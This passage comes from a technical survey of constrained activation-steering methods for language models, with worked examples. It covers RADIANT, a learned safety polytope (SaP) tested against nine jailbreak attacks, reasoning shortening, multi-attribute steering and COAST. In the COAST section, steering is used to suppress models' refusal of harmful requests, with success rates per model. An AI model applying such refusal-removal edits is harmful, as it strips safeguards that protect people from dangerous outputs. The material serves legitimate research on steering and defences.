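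But strength alone does not seem to explain the lead. On LLaMA-7B, RADIANT and ITI changed the model's next-token predictions by the same amount, a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.07, yet RADIANT produced many more true answers. Its maps also carried over to open questions from another dataset, NQOpen, where they raised True*Info from 17.2 to 20.7, while ITI lowered it slightly, to 17.0. A comparison on TruthfulQA with MiMiC, or with a well-tuned shift along each probe direction, would show more directly what the chance constraint contributes, but the researchers did not report one.

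On LLaMA-7B, training the probes took about 16 seconds per layer and solving the semidefinite program took about 52 seconds per head, or nearly half an hour for all 32 heads of a layer if the solver handles them one at a time. Once the maps exist, the method adds little to generation time. Answers took 3.1% longer to generate, compared with 2.5% longer with ITI. Because all the edited heads are in one layer, the model can process them in parallel, which reduced the slowdown to about 1.5%.

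### Toxicity

Nguyen and colleagues compared RADIANT with MiMiC on toxicity, following the set-up of Singh and colleagues. GPT-2 large generated 25 short continuations of each prompt, and an external classifier scored them. The first column of numbers is the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.

| Method | Highest toxicity score | Share rated toxic | Perplexity |
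|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 |
| Mean matching | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 |
| MiMiC (mean and covariance) | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |
| ITI | 0.31 | 0.12 | 33.1 |
| RADIANT | 0.27 | 0.09 | 27.1 |

RADIANT reduced toxicity about as much as MiMiC and kept perplexity lower. But Singh and colleagues applied MiMiC to the model's last hidden activation, while Nguyen and colleagues applied RADIANT to attention heads within a single layer, so the lower perplexity may come from the location of the edit instead of the constraint.

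## Several constraints at once: safety polytopes and quadratic programs

A condition on a single activation can involve several boundaries. Harmful text includes threats, fraud and sexual abuse, which may lie in different directions in activation space. A user may also want two attributes together, such as a tone that is expert and concise. Each requirement adds a constraint, and the edited activation has to satisfy all of them.

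### Polytopes and binding constraints

The activations that satisfy several linear constraints form a polytope, the region where the half-spaces overlap. Each flat side of it is a facet. (Mathematicians often reserve the word "polytope" for bounded regions, but papers on steering do not.) A polytope is convex, so the KKT conditions still identify its closest point. Stationarity now gives

$$\theta = -\sum_i \lambda_i w_i,$$

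a combination of the probe directions with the multipliers as weights. If a multiplier is positive, its constraint binds, and the edited activation lies exactly on that facet.

Once one knows which constraints bind, the multipliers follow from a small system of linear equations. Let the rows of $W_A$ be the directions of the binding constraints and let $b_A$ hold their limits. Setting the edited scores equal to the limits gives

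$$W_A W_A^\top \lambda_A = W_A x - b_A.$$

The hard part is finding out which constraints bind, because $K$ constraints allow up to $2^K$ combinations.

Suppose the activation is $(2,1)$ and the constraints are $x_1 \le 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. If both constraints bind, the equations give $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, so the edit is $(-2,-1)$ and the result is $(0,0)$. Both multipliers are positive, so all the KKT conditions hold, and this is the shortest edit that satisfies both constraints, with length 2.24. Projecting onto one half-space at a time is simpler but moves the activation further. Projecting onto $x_1 \le 0$ first moves it to $(0,1)$, and the second projection moves it to $(-0.5, 0.5)$, an edit of length 2.55. In the reverse order it ends at $(0,-0.5)$, an edit of length 2.5.

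For these two constraints, the full solution has four cases:

| Starting activation | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \le 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| $x_1 > 0$ and $x_2 \le 0$ | $x_1$ | 0 | $(0,\ x_2)$ |
| $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 \le x_2$ | 0 | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | $\big((x_1-x_2)/2,\ (x_2-x_1)/2\big)$ |
| $x_1 > x_2 > 0$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $x_2$ | $(0,\ 0)$ |

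The multipliers show which constraints determine the edit, and these may not be all the constraints that the original activation violates. For example, an activation at $(1,3)$ violates both constraints, but only the second binds, because moving the activation to $(-1,1)$ to satisfy the second also satisfies the first.

A constraint can also bind even if the original activation satisfies it. Suppose the second constraint is $x_2 \le x_1$ instead, which $(2,1)$ satisfies. Projecting onto the first half-space gives $(0,1)$, which violates the second constraint. Projecting that point onto the second half-space gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, which violates the first again. The constraint directions, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, form an obtuse angle, so each correction partly undoes the other. The joint solution is $(0,0)$, where both constraints bind.

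Some combinations of constraints have no solution. For example, no activation satisfies both $x_1 \le 0$ and $x_1 \ge 1$, so the feasible set is empty. The user then has to drop a constraint, relax a limit, or allow violations with a penalty.

Constraints from a few probes are unlikely to contradict each other, since an activation has thousands of entries and linear constraints always have a common solution if their directions are linearly independent. But even the nearest solution may be far from the original activation. Suppose two constraints each require a shift of length 1 along their own direction, and the cosine similarity of the directions is $c$. The shortest edit that satisfies both has length $\sqrt{2/(1+c)}$, which is 1.4 for perpendicular directions but 10 for a similarity of $-0.98$. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity of $-0.45$ between the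 steering vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone in Llama-3.2-3B, which would mean an edit of length 1.9.

### Learning a safety polytope

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learned a polytope of safe activations from examples labelled only as safe or unsafe. To train their method, the Safety Polytope (SaP), they ran adversarial prompts through three open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the layer-20 activation of every answer token. They gave each token the label of its whole answer, so a harmless opening word counted as unsafe if the answer later became harmful.

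SaP does not place its facets directly in activation space. A concept encoder, $E$, first turns the activation into 16,384 features by applying a linear layer and then a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each facet $k$ has a direction $\phi_k$ and a limit $\xi_k$ in this feature space, and training adjusts both together with the encoder. With $f_i$ for the features of example $i$ and $[\cdot]_+$ for the positive part of a number, the loss is

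$$\sum_{i\,\text{safe}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\kappa + \phi_k^\top f_i - \xi_k\big]_+ \;+\; \sum_{i\,\text{unsafe}}\big[\kappa - \phi_{z(i)}^\top f_i + \xi_{z(i)}\big]_+ \;+\; \lambda_f \sum_i \|f_i\|_1^2 \;+\; \lambda_\phi\|\phi\|^2.$$

The first sum penalises a safe example for every facet it does not clear by a margin $\kappa$, since a point inside a polytope must be on the right side of every facet. An unsafe example only has to be outside one facet, $z(i)$. The remaining terms favour small facet weights and features that are mostly zero.

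By default, $z(i)$ is the facet that the example violates most. This could assign nearly all the unsafe examples to one facet, so the training algorithm moves some of them at random to other facets that they also violate, until the assignments are diverse enough. Chen and colleagues found that the facets then specialised, even though training used no category labels. In a dataset about child abuse, one facet responded mainly to bullying and another to kidnapping.

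### Why the edit may miss the polytope

During generation, SaP looks for the smallest edit that brings the activation $x$ inside:

$$\min_h\ \|h - x\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi_k^\top E(h) \le \xi_k \ \text{ for every } k.$$

The objective is the L1 norm of the edit, the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, instead of its squared length. Minimizing the L1 norm tends to concentrate the edit in a few coordinates. With a single linear constraint, for example, the smallest edit by this measure changes only the coordinate with the largest weight.

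SaP does not solve this problem exactly. It takes 100 gradient steps on a penalised version with fixed weights:

$$\|h-x\|_1 + \lambda_{\text{unsafe}}\sum_k\big[\phi_k^\top E(h)-\xi_k\big]_+ + \lambda_{\text{safe}}\sum_k\big[\phi_k^\top E(h)-\xi_k\big]_-,$$

where $[\cdot]_-$ keeps only the negative part. Chen and colleagues describe this as a Lagrangian relaxation, but they choose the weights in advance instead of computing multipliers for each activation.

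A weight that is too small leaves the constraint violated. Suppose an activation is the single number 3 and the limit is 1, so the objective is $|h-3| + \lambda\max(0,\ h-1)$. The true multiplier is 1. With $\lambda = 4$, the minimum is at $h = 1$, which meets the limit. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the minimum is at $h = 3$, so the activation does not change. SaP uses these weights for Llama2 and Ministral, but real facets are steeper or flatter than the one in this example, so the example does not show which model's edits violate their constraints.

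The last term of the penalised problem rewards moving deeper into the polytope. For Qwen2, this term has a weight of 5,000, which can easily outweigh the penalty for moving. If it does, perhaps only the limit of 100 steps stops the edit, which would then neither be the smallest possible nor stop at the boundary.

The polytope is convex in feature space, but because the encoder uses a ReLU, the activations that map into it need not form a convex set. Gradient steps can therefore stall outside the polytope at a local minimum of the penalised cost. The feasible set is probably not empty, since it contains every safe training example that satisfies all the facets.

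### Results of the safety polytope

Chen and colleagues tested SaP against nine kinds of attack meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. The training data came from three of these attacks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the nine attacks, and the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It also includes results for an ordinary neural network of about the same size, which the researchers trained to classify the same activations and then used for steering in the same way.

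| | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, unedited | 12.92 | 55.77 | 27.57 |
| Attack success, SaP | 0.26 | 3.25 | 11.81 |
| Attack success, neural classifier | 5.1 | 40.5 | 16.4 |
| MMLU, unedited | 45.8 | 63.4 | 52.7 |
| MMLU, SaP | 45.7 | 63.3 | 52.7 |
| Classification accuracy, SaP | 91.2 | 90.8 | 84.0 |
| Classification accuracy, neural classifier | 97.3 | 92.9 | 87.6 |

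Nearly all of Qwen2's remaining 11.81% attack success rate comes from one attack that was absent from the training data and succeeded every time, with or without SaP. On the other eight attacks, the success rate fell from 18.5% to 0.8%. The Ministral results are the best evidence that the polytope works on unfamiliar attacks. For five of the six attacks absent from its training data, SaP cut the success rate from between 34% and 48% to below 3%. For the sixth, it cut the rate from 100% to 14%.

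The neural network classified activations more accurately than the polytope in all three models, but steered them less well. On Ministral, one attack succeeded 74% of the time with the network's edits and 48% without them. Chen and colleagues conclude that accurate classification is not enough for good steering, which also needs a good geometric model of safety. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because the penalty weights that suit SaP vary enormously from model to model and a neural classifier may need different ones.

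On Ministral, SaP produced incoherent text under many of the attacks. Incoherent answers are unlikely to count as successful attacks, so they may explain part of the fall in attack success rate from 55.77% to 3.25%. The steady MMLU score does not rule this out, because multiple-choice questions require hardly any writing. When the researchers instead replaced each token that the polytope flagged as unsafe with the word "Sorry", Ministral's MMLU score fell to 28.5%, so the polytope must flag activations on many harmless exam questions. SaP's edits evidently did not change the model's answers to those questions, but they might do more damage in a longer text. In ordinary conversations, a judge model rated Ministral higher with SaP than without, but rated Qwen2 lower, at 5.49 instead of 6.03 out of 10.

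Several facets worked better than one. On the seven attacks used in this comparison, attack success on Llama2 fell below 0.1% with 20 facets, and the other two models kept improving up to about 30 facets. On another dataset, which covers 14 categories of harm, Ministral's average accuracy per category rose from 76.8% with one facet to 82.5% with 40. The gain was much smaller when one polytope had to cover all the categories together, with accuracy rising from 79.5–81.2% with one facet to 80.3–82.2% with the chosen number. Many facets rarely activated on the training data, so far fewer constraints may ever bind than are learned.

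The concept encoder made a larger difference on Ministral, where the average success rate over the seven attacks was 1.7% with the encoder and 51.5% without it. Qwen2 did at least as well without it. Without the encoder, the constraints would be linear in the activation and the edit problem would be convex, so an exact solution would be easy to compute. SaP loses that convexity by using the encoder, but on Ministral the resulting region describes safety better.

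### Shorter reasoning with a quadratic program

In *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space*, Hou, Li and You (2026) kept the constraints linear and solved the problem exactly. Their models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and often check the same step repeatedly. Ideally, no step would make a correct answer less likely, and each would save at least as many later tokens as it uses. Measuring this requires sampling many continuations of each step, so the researchers approximated the set of efficient steps with a polytope.

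They gave each model 300 mathematics questions with the correct answers and asked for compact derivations. They also collected the model's ordinary reasoning on the same questions. They ran both kinds of text through the model and recorded the activations at the blank lines between steps. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, reduced each activation to 10 to 16 numbers. In this smaller space, the compact steps formed a dense cluster, with the ordinary steps scattered around it.

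To enclose the cluster, Hou and colleagues divided the ordinary steps into eight groups and trained a linear classifier to separate each group from the compact steps, which gave eight half-spaces, $w_m^\top z + b_m \le 0$. They then shifted each boundary outwards until its half-space contained at least 90% of the compact steps and their mean. The polytope cannot be empty because the mean satisfies all eight constraints. Each half-space can exclude a different 10% of the compact steps, so the construction guarantees only that the polytope contains at least 20% of them, though the real share is probably much higher.

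Let $U$ be the matrix that reduces an activation $x$ to $z = Ux$. At each blank line, in one layer, the method solves the quadratic program

$$z^* = \arg\min_u \tfrac12\|u - z\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_m^\top u + b'_m \le 0 \ \text{ for } m = 1,\dots,8,$$

where $b'_m$ sets the shifted boundary, and then updates the activation to $x + U^\top(z^* - z)$. This leaves everything outside the reduced space unchanged. It is also the shortest edit in the full activation space, because the constraints depend only on $z$.

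A general-purpose solver needed 1.7 to 5.3 milliseconds for each program. It ran on the computer's main processor, so the data also had to travel from the graphics processor and back. To avoid this, Hou and colleagues computed all the cases in advance, as in the four-row table for two constraints above. Each combination of binding constraints applies in its own region, where the solution is a fixed matrix times $z$ plus a constant vector. With eight constraints there are at most 256 combinations, and the stored solutions took up less than 2 megabytes. Finding the region and applying its formula during generation took 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds. The approach would become impractical with dozens of facets, as in SaP, because the number of possible regions doubles with each added constraint.

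The researchers tested four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. In all 24 combinations, the models used 11.8 to 52.8% fewer tokens and accuracy rose. The table gives the results without and with the edits on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME 2025, a harder contest.

| Model | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 tokens | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME tokens |
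|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.1 → 83.2 | 4,476 → 2,949 | 17.3 → 26.7 | 11,811 → 8,502 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.6 → 92.2 | 3,647 → 2,599 | 26.9 → 39.0 | 11,209 → 9,042 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 → 95.8 | 4,587 → 3,550 | 60.2 → 67.1 | 16,835 → 14,809 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.2 → 96.8 | 4,559 → 3,510 | 67.1 → 70.4 | 16,019 → 13,144 |

The token savings are large and consistent. Accuracy on MATH500 rises by about one percentage point or less, which could be chance with 500 questions. The researchers also used this benchmark to choose the method's settings. The gains on AIME are larger, but some may come from the length limit. The two DeepSeek models had to finish within 16,384 tokens, so shorter reasoning leaves fewer answers cut off. With 16 attempts at every AIME problem, three of the four models solved the same share with and without the edits. The method seems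 to make models more reliable on problems they could already solve rather than help them solve new ones.

As intended, words typical of self-checking became less frequent on MATH500, falling from 28.5 to 6.0 per answer in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 22.3 to 3.6 in the 14-billion-parameter one. Polytopes built from school arithmetic or science questions also shortened the smallest model's reasoning on AIME and raised its accuracy. Time per request fell by 25 to 38%. Using four or fewer constraints saved few tokens, which suggests that one flat boundary would not have been enough.

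### Several attributes without a feasible set

SaP and the reasoning method both use many constraints to describe a single attribute. Researchers who steer several attributes at once more often combine steering vectors or gradients without constraining the edited activation. Neither polytope study includes a comparison with these methods.

Simply adding the vectors for several attributes works poorly. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the vectors' lengths differed by a factor of up to 2.8 within one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, so the longest vector dominates the sum, and the dominant attribute changes from layer to layer. Vectors that point in similar directions also add up to too large an edit, while opposed vectors partly cancel.

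K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, introduced, replaces the separate vectors with one small neural network that scores all the attributes together. The method moves the activation along the gradient that raises the scores of wanted attributes and lowers those of unwanted ones:

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\nabla_x\Big(\operatorname{mean}_{j\,\text{unwanted}}\, g_j(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{j\,\text{wanted}}\, g_j(x)\Big),$$

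where $g_j$ is the network's raw score for attribute $j$. No score tells it to stop. To set $\alpha$, the researchers searched for the largest value at which a judge model still found the text coherent. This limits the damage to the prose, but it does not ensure that any attribute reaches a particular level, and an attribute that is already strong still adds to the push.

On OLMo-2-7B, K-Steering raised a separate classifier's average probability for the chosen tones by 0.37 for one tone, 0.21 for two and 0.09 for three. Averaging the fixed vectors raised it by 0.11, 0.13 and 0.04. K-Steering's gains shrink partly because the probabilities of all the tones sum to 1, so the average over three tones cannot exceed one third. The results were less favourable when Oozeer and colleagues asked a judge model to compare the two methods' text on the combinations where the classifier measured the largest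 difference. K-Steering won four of the five comparisons with one attribute and four of five with two, but only two of five with three.

MAT-Steer keeps one vector per attribute but decides at each token how much of it to use. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, defined the edit as

$$\theta = \sum_t \mathrm{sigmoid}(u_t^\top x + c_t)\, v_t,$$

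followed by a rescaling that restores the activation's original length. Each sigmoid acts as a gate for its vector $v_t$. Training brings the edited activations of undesirable texts closer to those of desirable ones, with penalties for opening a gate on a desirable text, for opening too many gates, and for vectors that are not perpendicular.

Like a Lagrange multiplier, a gate is close to zero where no edit is needed. The toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on toxic sentences and 0.08 on neutral ones. But a gate cannot exceed 1, so it can't keep growing until the constraint holds, as a multiplier does. The largest possible push is therefore the same however far the activation is from the desired region. The perpendicularity is also encouraged only by a penalty, which training can trade off against the other terms in the loss.

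On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% for truthfulness, from 48.1% to 57.6% for toxicity and from 51.8% to 60.3% for bias. Leaving out the perpendicularity penalty lowered the truthfulness score to 59.7%, and leaving out the penalty for editing desirable texts lowered it to 57.4%. Avoiding edits to activations that don't need them therefore mattered more here than keeping the vectors perpendicular. A half-space constraint avoids such edits automatically.

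### Orthogonal coordinates

Two methods from 2026 use geometry instead of training to handle overlapping directions. ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, gives each attribute a unit direction $\hat v_k$ and a gate, $g_k = \max(0,\ -\hat v_k^\top x)$. The gate equals the multiplier that projection would use to enforce a floor of 0 on that attribute alone. ORBIT then adds up the directions, weighted by their gates, instead of solving for the multipliers jointly. It rotates the part of the activation that lies in their shared subspace until that part points along the sum, which preserves the activation's length. In tests on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, ORBIT steered several attributes more evenly than adding the vectors did.

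The rotation can still improve one attribute while worsening another. Suppose two directions have a cosine similarity of $-0.6$ and, in their shared plane, the activation's components along them are $-1$ and $-0.1$. The first gate is ten times the second, so the rotation mostly follows the first direction, and the second component falls from $-0.1$ to about $-0.7$. A quadratic program with a floor of 0 on both components would raise both to 0. ORBIT acts at two points in every layer, so a later rotation may reverse this drop.

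*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to imposing a constraint. For a single trait with unit direction $u$, its edit is $x \leftarrow x + (\tau - u^\top x)\,u$, which sets the component along $u$ to a chosen target $\tau$, as the clamp for speech synthesis does. This is the minimum-norm edit that satisfies $u^\top(x+\theta) = \tau$, although the paper does not derive it from an optimisation problem.

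If the components for several traits are set one after another, the result depends on the order, as it does when projecting onto one half-space at a time. The researchers therefore write the relevant part of the activation as a combination of the trait directions, $\sum_j z_j u_j$, and set the coefficients $z_j$ together. The order then no longer matters, and changing one coefficient leaves the others unchanged. However, changing $z_j$ still moves the activation along $u_j$. The directions for power-seeking and for coordinating with other AI systems have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so raising one coefficient by 1 raises the component along the other direction by 0.87. A later layer that uses this component would still respond to the change.

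This may be why interference fell but did not disappear. Ogasawara and colleagues measured how much a trait's score in Llama 2 7B Chat varied as they changed the setting of a second, closely related trait. The average variation was 1.51 when they added vectors and 0.83 when they used the combined coordinates. When they set the components one after the other, it was 0.36 for the trait set last but 0.98 for the trait set first.

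They also tried to compare their method with MAT-Steer, but the unedited models scored too differently for a fair comparison. On the toxicity questions, unedited accuracy was 89.0% in their set-up and 48.1% in MAT-Steer's. In their own tests, the version without orthogonal coordinates did slightly better on all three benchmarks.

Another experiment tested edits meant to make the model warmer and less sycophantic at the same time. Adding both vectors reduced sycophancy from 85.0 to 51.5%, but it also reduced warmth from 61.5 to 30.0%. With the combined coordinates, sycophancy again fell to 51.5%, but warmth fell only to 43.0%. The two requirements are mathematically compatible, because some points in the activation space satisfy both. But the training texts contained hardly any examples in that region, so moving an activation there may not have the intended effect on the text.

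## Limiting side effects: COAST and in-distribution steering

Pushing an activation towards one attribute can change others, so the minimum-norm edit is not always the least harmful. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that these side effects are systematic and that their size depends largely on the behaviour affected. Some methods restrict how far an edit may shift the model's predictions, as *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) notes. COAST and in-distribution steering restrict the edited activation itself.

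*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* introduced COAST, short for COllateral-damage Minimizing Activation STeering. The method fixes an activation's length and its alignment with a target direction, then minimises the expected change along other features. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) uses the same name for an unrelated method, which multiplies the activations of robot-control models by a gate.

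### Changing the direction but not the length

Adding a steering vector usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Norm-preserving methods change only the direction. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) justifies this by noting that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 rescale every activation to a standard length before each block of a layer, then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. The input to the block therefore depends on the activation's direction, not its length.

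The simplest norm-preserving edit, spherical linear interpolation (Slerp), rotates the activation straight towards the target. Let $x$ be the activation rescaled to length 1, $d$ the target direction, also of length 1, and $\alpha$ the desired alignment, meaning the cosine of the angle between the edited activation and $d$. The result is

$$y = \alpha d + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\ \frac{x - (d^\top x)\,d}{\|x - (d^\top x)\,d\|},$$

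which one then multiplies by the original length. The fraction is the part of the activation perpendicular to $d$, rescaled to length 1. A larger share for the target leaves less for everything else. At an alignment of 0.6 the perpendicular part has length 0.8, and at 0.9 it has length 0.44.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the idea on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity were about as accurate on rescaled activations as on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than chance, so the attributes are encoded mostly in the activation's direction. But keeping the length fixed did harm when the edit was strong. At an alignment of 0.7, making the rotated activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed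 the attribute scores.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information. But lengthening an activation scales the target feature and everything else by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. Another possible explanation is that what later layers add to the residual stream changes a longer activation proportionally less.

The case for keeping activation lengths fixed also varies between models. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* reports that lengths at a given layer cluster tightly in the four models it studies, but Aparin and Gaintseva found much more variation in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen. *GGSS* (2026) compared rotation with addition in models that process images and text. It found no clear difference at 4 and 7 billion parameters, but rotation was clearly better at 12 billion.

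Vu and Nguyen's Angular Steering rotates the part of an activation that lies in a fixed plane to a chosen angle and leaves the rest unchanged. One axis of the plane is the target direction, and the other captures how that direction varies across layers. On most of the models they tested, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, benchmark scores held up at every angle. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which lost accuracy over about a third of the circle, perhaps because other features also lie partly in the plane.

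### The collateral damage measure

A fixed length and a fixed alignment still leave many possible edits. To choose among them, COAST needs a measure of harm. If $f$ is the direction of some other feature, an edit from $x$ to $y$ changes the activation's component along $f$ by $f^\top(y-x)$. The collateral damage is the average square of this change over all the other features:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f^\top(y-x))^2\big] = (y-x)^\top M\,(y-x), \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[ff^\top].$$

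The full problem is then

$$\min_y\ (y-x)^\top M\,(y-x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|y\| = 1, \quad d^\top y = \alpha.$$

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so the researchers replace $M$ with the second-moment matrix of the activations, $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$, which is like the covariance matrix but without subtracting the mean. They estimate it from 100,000 tokens of web text. This matrix gives the most weight to features that appear often or strongly in text, and it accounts for features that appear together.

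A three-dimensional example shows the effect. The activation starts at $x = (1,0,0)$, the target direction is $d = (0,1,0)$, the desired alignment is 0.6, and the matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0.8\\ 0 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Slerp gives $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, with damage $0.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.40$. The optimum is about $(0.72, 0.6, -0.35)$, which lowers the damage to 0.23 but lengthens the edit from 0.63 to 0.75.

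The coupling of 0.8 means that the second and third coordinates tend to rise and fall together, so the direction $(0,1,1)/\sqrt2$ carries a large weight. Slerp moves the activation by 0.42 along this direction, and the optimal edit moves it by 0.18. The optimal edit moves the activation further along $(0,1,-1)/\sqrt2$, by 0.67 compared with slerp's 0.42, but that direction has only a ninth of the weight.

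### Why the KKT conditions are not enough

Both constraints are equalities, so their multipliers $\lambda$ (for the length) and $\mu$ (for the alignment) can take either sign. Stationarity reads $2M(y-x) + 2\lambda y + \mu d = 0$, which gives

$$y = (M + \lambda I)^{-1}\big(Mx - \tfrac{\mu}{2}d\big).$$

The paper's appendix uses the alignment constraint to express $\mu$ in terms of $\lambda$. This leaves one equation, $\|y(\lambda)\| = 1$, which a standard root-finding method can solve. The method computes one eigendecomposition of $M$ for each place it edits. Each activation then needs two matrix-vector products and a search over $\lambda$.

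In the example, the first and third rows of the stationarity condition give $y_1 = 1/(1+\lambda)$ and $y_3 = -0.48/(1+\lambda)$. The length constraint requires $y_1^2 + y_3^2 = 0.64$, so $1+\lambda$ is either 1.387 or $-1.387$. The positive value gives the optimum, while the negative value gives $(-0.72, 0.6, 0.35)$, which has a damage of 3.77, the highest of any feasible point. Both points meet the KKT conditions because a sphere is not convex, as in the earlier example of the circle.

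An activation with $p$ numbers normally has up to $2(p-1)$ such points. (The paper's proof gives $2(p-2)$, which is too few for some three-dimensional cases.) The paper proposes finding every root and comparing the results, but one root $\lambda$ is enough if $M + \lambda I$ has no negative eigenvalue among the directions perpendicular to $d$. The Lagrangian is then convex over all points with the required alignment, so the optimality proof for convex problems carries over. In the example, this condition is $\lambda \ge -1$, which rules out the bad root.

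Without the fixed length, the problem would be convex and have a closed-form solution. Requiring only that the component along $d$ equal 0.6 gives the edit $(0, 0.6, -0.48)$, a multiple of $M^{-1}d$, with damage of just 0.13. But the activation's length grows to 1.26, so its cosine with $d$ is 0.48, not 0.6.

### The iterative version

For speed, the main paper uses gradient descent instead of root-finding. If we picture the sphere as a globe with $d$ at its pole, the feasible set is a circle of latitude. COAST starts at the Slerp point, computes the gradient of the damage, and removes any part of the gradient that would change the length or the alignment. It then steps along the circle in the direction that reduces the damage, so each new point satisfies both constraints exactly.

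The researchers state a theorem that this descent, with infinitely small steps, always reaches the global optimum. The theorem is false for some weighting matrices. For example, with $x$, $d$ and $\alpha$ as above, suppose the coordinates have weights of 1, 5 and 5, with a coupling of 2 between the first and second. The Slerp point $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ then has damage 1.36 and is a local minimum, so the descent never leaves it, although the point $(-0.8, 0.6, 0)$ has lower damage, 0.72. The proof fails because it writes the starting point as a multiple of $x - \alpha d$, which is correct only if the activation already has the desired alignment.

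The error matters little for the experiments, in which the researchers took only one step, of size 0.3, after dividing $M$ by its largest eigenvalue. In the original example, one step reaches $(0.78, 0.6, -0.16)$ and reduces the damage from 0.40 to 0.28, about 70% of the possible reduction. One step may achieve less with real activations. If a few directions have much larger weights than the rest, it barely adjusts the edit along the others, and the result stays close to Slerp.

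The experiments also replaced the fixed alignment $\alpha$ with $\alpha\,|d^\top x|$ for each token and location, to limit changes to activations that are mostly unrelated to the target. Since $\alpha$ lies between $-1$ and 1, the edit can weaken or reverse an activation's alignment but never strengthen it. The activation in the example is perpendicular to $d$, so this rule would leave it unchanged. The experiments therefore tested suppressing or reversing a feature, and they provide little evidence of how well COAST would strengthen one.

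### Results of COAST

The researchers tested COAST on four chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used it to weaken the models' refusal of harmful requests, and the success rate is the share of such requests the models then fulfilled. They measured general ability with six short benchmarks of 100 questions each.

On Gemma-2-9B, ActAdd reached a success rate of 30 to 40% only with a 10 to 20% drop in performance. Angular Steering preserved performance but succeeded less than 10% of the time. Across the four models, COAST achieved up to 20% higher accuracy than ActAdd at the same success rate, and up to 30% higher success rates than Angular Steering.

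Slerp achieved nearly the same results as COAST, however. The table gives percentages, averaged over the full range of steering strengths.

| Model | Success, Slerp | Success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |

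COAST and Slerp perform similarly, and each does better in some cases. The researchers suggest that tuning the step size more finely would remove the cases where Slerp does better. In these experiments, the weighting matrix adds little, so most of COAST's advantage over ActAdd and Angular Steering must come from what it shares with Slerp.

They attribute Angular Steering's low success rates to its fixed plane, which they say limits the alignment it can reach. But the plane contains the target direction, so Angular Steering could reach every alignment that the adjusted rule requires of COAST if both used the same direction. A more likely cause is that Angular Steering used one target direction throughout, while COAST and Slerp used a separate one at each location.

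To test the damage measure, the researchers applied ActAdd and COAST to Qwen2.5-14B at various strengths. The correlation between average damage and accuracy was below $-0.9$ on all six benchmarks, so the measure predicts loss of ability well for this model. However, a stronger edit tends to both increase damage and reduce accuracy, so the length of the edit might predict the loss just as well, a comparison the researchers did not report.

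COAST slowed generation by 0.9 to 4.0%, compared with 0.5 to 2.6% for Slerp. It must also keep one matrix in memory for each of two locations in every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 64 matrices with a total of about 1.1 billion numbers, roughly an eighth of the number of weights in the model.

### Limiting the distance from a target group

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) introduces IDS, a method that applies the strongest push that keeps the edited activation among those the model computes when it shows the target behaviour. Like LiSeCo's reversed formulation, IDS maximises the effect within a limit, but it adjusts the strength to each activation.

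The researchers first separate prompts on which a model naturally shows the behaviour from those on which it does not. They record the activation at the last token of each prompt, and the difference between the two groups' means gives the steering vector $v$. Principal component analysis then reduces the activations to the directions that account for 40% of their variance. In this smaller space, let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the target group, let $e$ be the difference between the current activation and $\mu$, and let $q$ be the reduced version of $v$. The problem is

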